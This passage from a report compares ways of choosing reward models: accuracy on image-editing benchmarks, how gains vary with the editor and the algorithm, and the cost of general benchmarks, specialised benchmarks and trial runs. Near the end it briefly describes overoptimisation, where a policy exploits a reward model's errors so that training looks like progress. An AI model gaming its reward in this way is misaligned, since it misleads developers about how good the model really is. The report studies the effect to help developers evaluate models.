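| With captions | 82.3% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| With explanations (JRM) | 85.1% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The four reward models rank in the same order in all three columns and on a second benchmark, MMRB2. Four models would match a given order by chance one time in 24. Without the shuffled version, which the researchers deliberately made worse, three models remain and the chance is one in six. This is the strongest result for a specialised benchmark among these domains, but these reward models differ in one respect, while developers usually compare candidates that differ in many.

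#### Different kinds of edit

The ranking is less stable within image editing. Luo and colleagues report accuracy by type of edit for 12 reward models, counting single and averaged ratings from the same model as separate entries. The Spearman correlation between the models' accuracies on simple edits to a subject (adding, removing or replacing it) and on advanced edits, such as changing text or movement, is only 0.57. EditScore-7B with averaged ratings beat GPT-5 on the simple edits, 77.1% to 70.8%, but lost to it on the advanced ones, 68.3% to 74.6%. The overall score may therefore be a poor guide for someone building an editor for text in images.

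#### Different editors

How much a reward model helps also depends on the image editor. When Luo and colleagues used EditScore for best-of-N selection with three editors, OmniGen2 gained most and Qwen-Image-Edit least, which they attribute to Qwen-Image-Edit's earlier training. The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where JRM raised OmniGen2's GEdit-Bench score by 1.00, from 6.42, but that of the stronger UniRef-Image-Edit by only 0.12, from 7.46. Gains this small make reward models hard to tell apart, as with the stronger policies that Malik and colleagues tried.

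Best-of-N gains did not predict which editor would gain most from training. In reinforcement learning with EditScore-7B, Flux-Kontext-dev improved by 0.72 and OmniGen2 by 0.40. Changing the algorithm had an even larger effect. With a newer variant of the same method, OmniGen2 reached 7.21 instead of 6.68, and this difference is larger than the one between GPT-4.1 and the worst reward model in the first table.

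#### Equal accuracy again

Luo and colleagues also trained two versions of EditScore-7B on the same images, one with ratings from GPT-4.1 and one with ratings from GPT-5. Their accuracies were practically equal, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the GPT-4.1 version's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53. The policy trained with the GPT-4.1 version was slightly better, by 0.08 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.07 with GPT-5.

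The researchers see this as support for Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance, but the support is weak. In another of the researchers' comparisons on the same test, the 95% interval extends about 0.17 points on either side of the estimate, which is twice this difference. The larger spread could also come from differences between prompts, which the theory does not cover.

### General benchmark, specialised benchmark or trial run

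A developer choosing a reward model for a new domain can look up scores on a general benchmark, find or build a benchmark for that domain, or briefly train a policy with each candidate.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | Which candidates are poor at most things | Weaknesses specific to the domain or the policy | Minutes per candidate, or nothing if the scores are public |
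| Specialised benchmark | How accurately each candidate judges responses in the domain | Scores too close together, and errors that appear only in training | Labels once, then minutes per candidate |
| Trial run | What each reward does to the developer's own policy | Overoptimisation that starts later, and small differences hidden by noise | Hours on several GPUs per candidate |

General benchmarks take so few resources to run that there is little reason to skip them. A developer can look first at scores in the domain closest to the intended use. RewardBench 2's maths scores, for example, were a good guide to results in maths. But the top-ranked reward model may not train the best policy. In the checklist experiment, a highly ranked one made the policy worse on two of the five tests.

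Specialised benchmarks vary greatly in cost. Xie and colleagues paid $14.53 for GPT-4o to label 3,000 scientific answers. For EditReward-Bench, pairs of experts discussed every set of images. GPT-4o's labels are good enough if the developer wants to reproduce its judgement, and people can check a sample. If the responses come from the developer's own policy, the developer can also use them to measure each candidate reward model's reward variance without further labelling.

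**Trial runs** are the only method of the three that includes the training algorithm. They would have exposed the problems with the 8B probe in the science experiment and the unstable reward model B in the software experiment, both of which looked fine beforehand. In the checklist experiment, one DPO run took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, not counting the time to score the responses. In the science experiment, Xie and colleagues timed GRPO runs with two judges, which took between 9 and 11 hours.

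A trial that uses little compute can still misjudge a reward model. A reward model that passes a DPO trial may fail in reinforcement learning, where the policy has more chances to exploit the reward model's errors. Stopping a trial early can also mislead. In the software experiment, the policy trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first than the one trained with tests alone, but it improved less in the later stages, so a developer who stopped the runs early would have overestimated SWE-RM's advantage.

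The result also depends on who or what grades the policy's answers. If the reward model grades them, overoptimisation looks like progress. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o, which their probes had learned to imitate, so it may have favoured the probes over the judge with written verdicts. A member of the research team also compared answers from the untrained policy and the policy trained with the best probe, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained policy on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6. That confirms a large improvement, but it doesn't show that this probe was better than the other judges.

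The three methods work best when used in order from least to most expensive. With ten candidates, one DPO trial each would take 240 GPU-hours, and the developer couldn't tell whether a good result came from the reward model or from chance. If the two kinds of benchmark can first reduce the ten candidates to three, two trials of each would take 144 GPU-hours and would also give a rough idea of how much results vary between trials.
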